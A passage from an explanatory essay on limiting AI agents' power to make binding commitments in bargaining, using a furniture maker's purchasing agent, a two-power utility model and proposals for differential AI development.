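The group may drop the idea if most of the danger turns out to come from commitment races in general, which a checklist can do little about. It might also find that simply making AI systems and their overseers aware of the problem prevents most mistakes. Its planned appeal to AI companies asks only for precautions that take little effort, not major changes to training.

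The purchasing agent can stake at most $100,000 a year on final offers, which is 10% of the firm's spending. Forethought uses the same percentage as an example limit on how much of their future resources individuals could stake. Its model of two great powers shows how little such a limit can require them to give up. Suppose each power has an even chance of winning, and they agree only that the winner will give the loser 10% of its 10,000 units. The winner keeps 9,000 and the loser ends up with 1,001. Each side would value this prospect as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 for the race without the agreement and 5,000 for an equal split.

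Measured by the powers' own logarithmic utilities, the capped deal gives each side about 87% of the benefit of sharing equally, and the winner would gain less by breaking its promise. The result depends on both sides being very averse to risk, but it suggests that small early commitments can achieve much of what large ones would.

### How the policy could fail

If suppliers' agents face no such limits, the policy leaves the furniture maker exposed, like the agent in the earlier games that cannot commit. A supplier could announce that it will never sell below $58, and an agent that judges each offer by its consequences would pay. The furniture maker has some protection because its manager can refuse and its agent can turn to two other suppliers, but a firm with only one possible supplier would have less. Payment platforms could reduce the problem by limiting both buyers' and sellers' agents,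 which a single developer cannot do.

Measuring bargaining wisdom is harder than the table suggests. The calculation for small orders assumes that real negotiations resemble the tests, but a dishonest supplier would search for a trick that works and use it every week. An error that occurred in fewer than 1% of tests could then occur in every order. The monthly budget would still limit the firm's loss to $10,000 before the mandate expired. Budgets and expiry dates therefore give protection that doesn't depend on the quality of the tests.

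People also disagree about how much understanding to require. Forethought compares its proposed test with the rules on consent to organ donation, euthanasia and some elective surgery, where people dispute the right standard. A purchasing agent's mistakes show up in the accounts, but no comparable record exists for the questions DiGiovanni calls wisdom concepts. A good record of buying plywood is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent should commit a country to a treaty.

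Waiting for evidence can also block good commitments. Suppose neither the furniture maker nor its supplier knows whether a shortage is coming, and both want to fix a price for the year. By the time the agent has qualified to sign, the shortage may have arrived. The manager can sign instead, since the policy restricts only the agent. This works less well when events move too fast for people, or when managers get so many requests that they approve them without reading. Biometric Update reports that Ryan Galluzzo of the US standards agency NIST has warned of this "consent exhaustion" in connection with rules for agents. Forethought concedes that its safeguards would block some deals that ought to happen.

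Strict rules can also backfire. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI system that cannot adopt a surrogate goal because nobody is left alive to approve it. Suppose the furniture maker forbids its agent to change any signed contract without the manager's approval. If the supplier's warehouse floods while the manager is on a flight, both agents may want to cancel a delivery, but the rule prevents it. The firm could let the agent release both sides from a contract if the manager does not answer within an hour, but a supplier who regretted a low price could then wait for the manager to travel and invent a flood. The exception would be safer if it covered only small deliveries and required the supplier to prove the damage later.

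A staged policy withholds commitment ability, but society could also speed up bargaining wisdom. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes that an international project limit the most dangerous AI abilities while governments encourage the most helpful ones with grants, prizes or advance promises to buy. The helpful abilities include forecasting, ethical deliberation and finding agreements that benefit everyone involved. A country may gain when its rival is better at finding such agreements, so it has less reason to keep tools for this to itself.

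The proposed limits apply to very large training runs that aim to automate AI research or could lead to other catastrophic technologies. Forethought thinks a project could enforce them because only a few organisations can afford such runs. But it worries that the limits would miss some dangerous abilities, and that others could retrain permitted models to do prohibited things. The ability to commit is even harder to restrict this way, because anyone can connect an existing agent to a blockchain wallet. Encouraging wisdom therefore looks more practical than preventing commitment everywhere.

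Critics of differential development say that it can favour safe work that changes little. Suppose one team writes a test of whether agents recognise an even split, which advances bargaining wisdom by a week and commitment ability not at all. Another team studies renegotiation clauses, which advances wisdom by three months but also produces four months' worth of new techniques for binding agents. If funders compare the three months with the four, the second project looks harmful. But if others would have published the same techniques a month later, the project brings commitment ability forward by only one month, so wisdom gains two months relative to commitment ability.

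Funders would have to estimate what others were about to publish, which is difficult. They would also need a way to measure progress. Clifton and Martin (2022) say in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* that knowing whether such work succeeds requires rigorous definition and measurement.

The Center on Long-Term Risk faces this trade-off with its benchmark for research on safe Pareto improvements. Training on the benchmark might also improve models' general conceptual reasoning, so the group plans to keep it internal for now. This avoids speeding up progress in other abilities, but it also prevents AI companies from using the benchmark to train models to reason better about bargaining.
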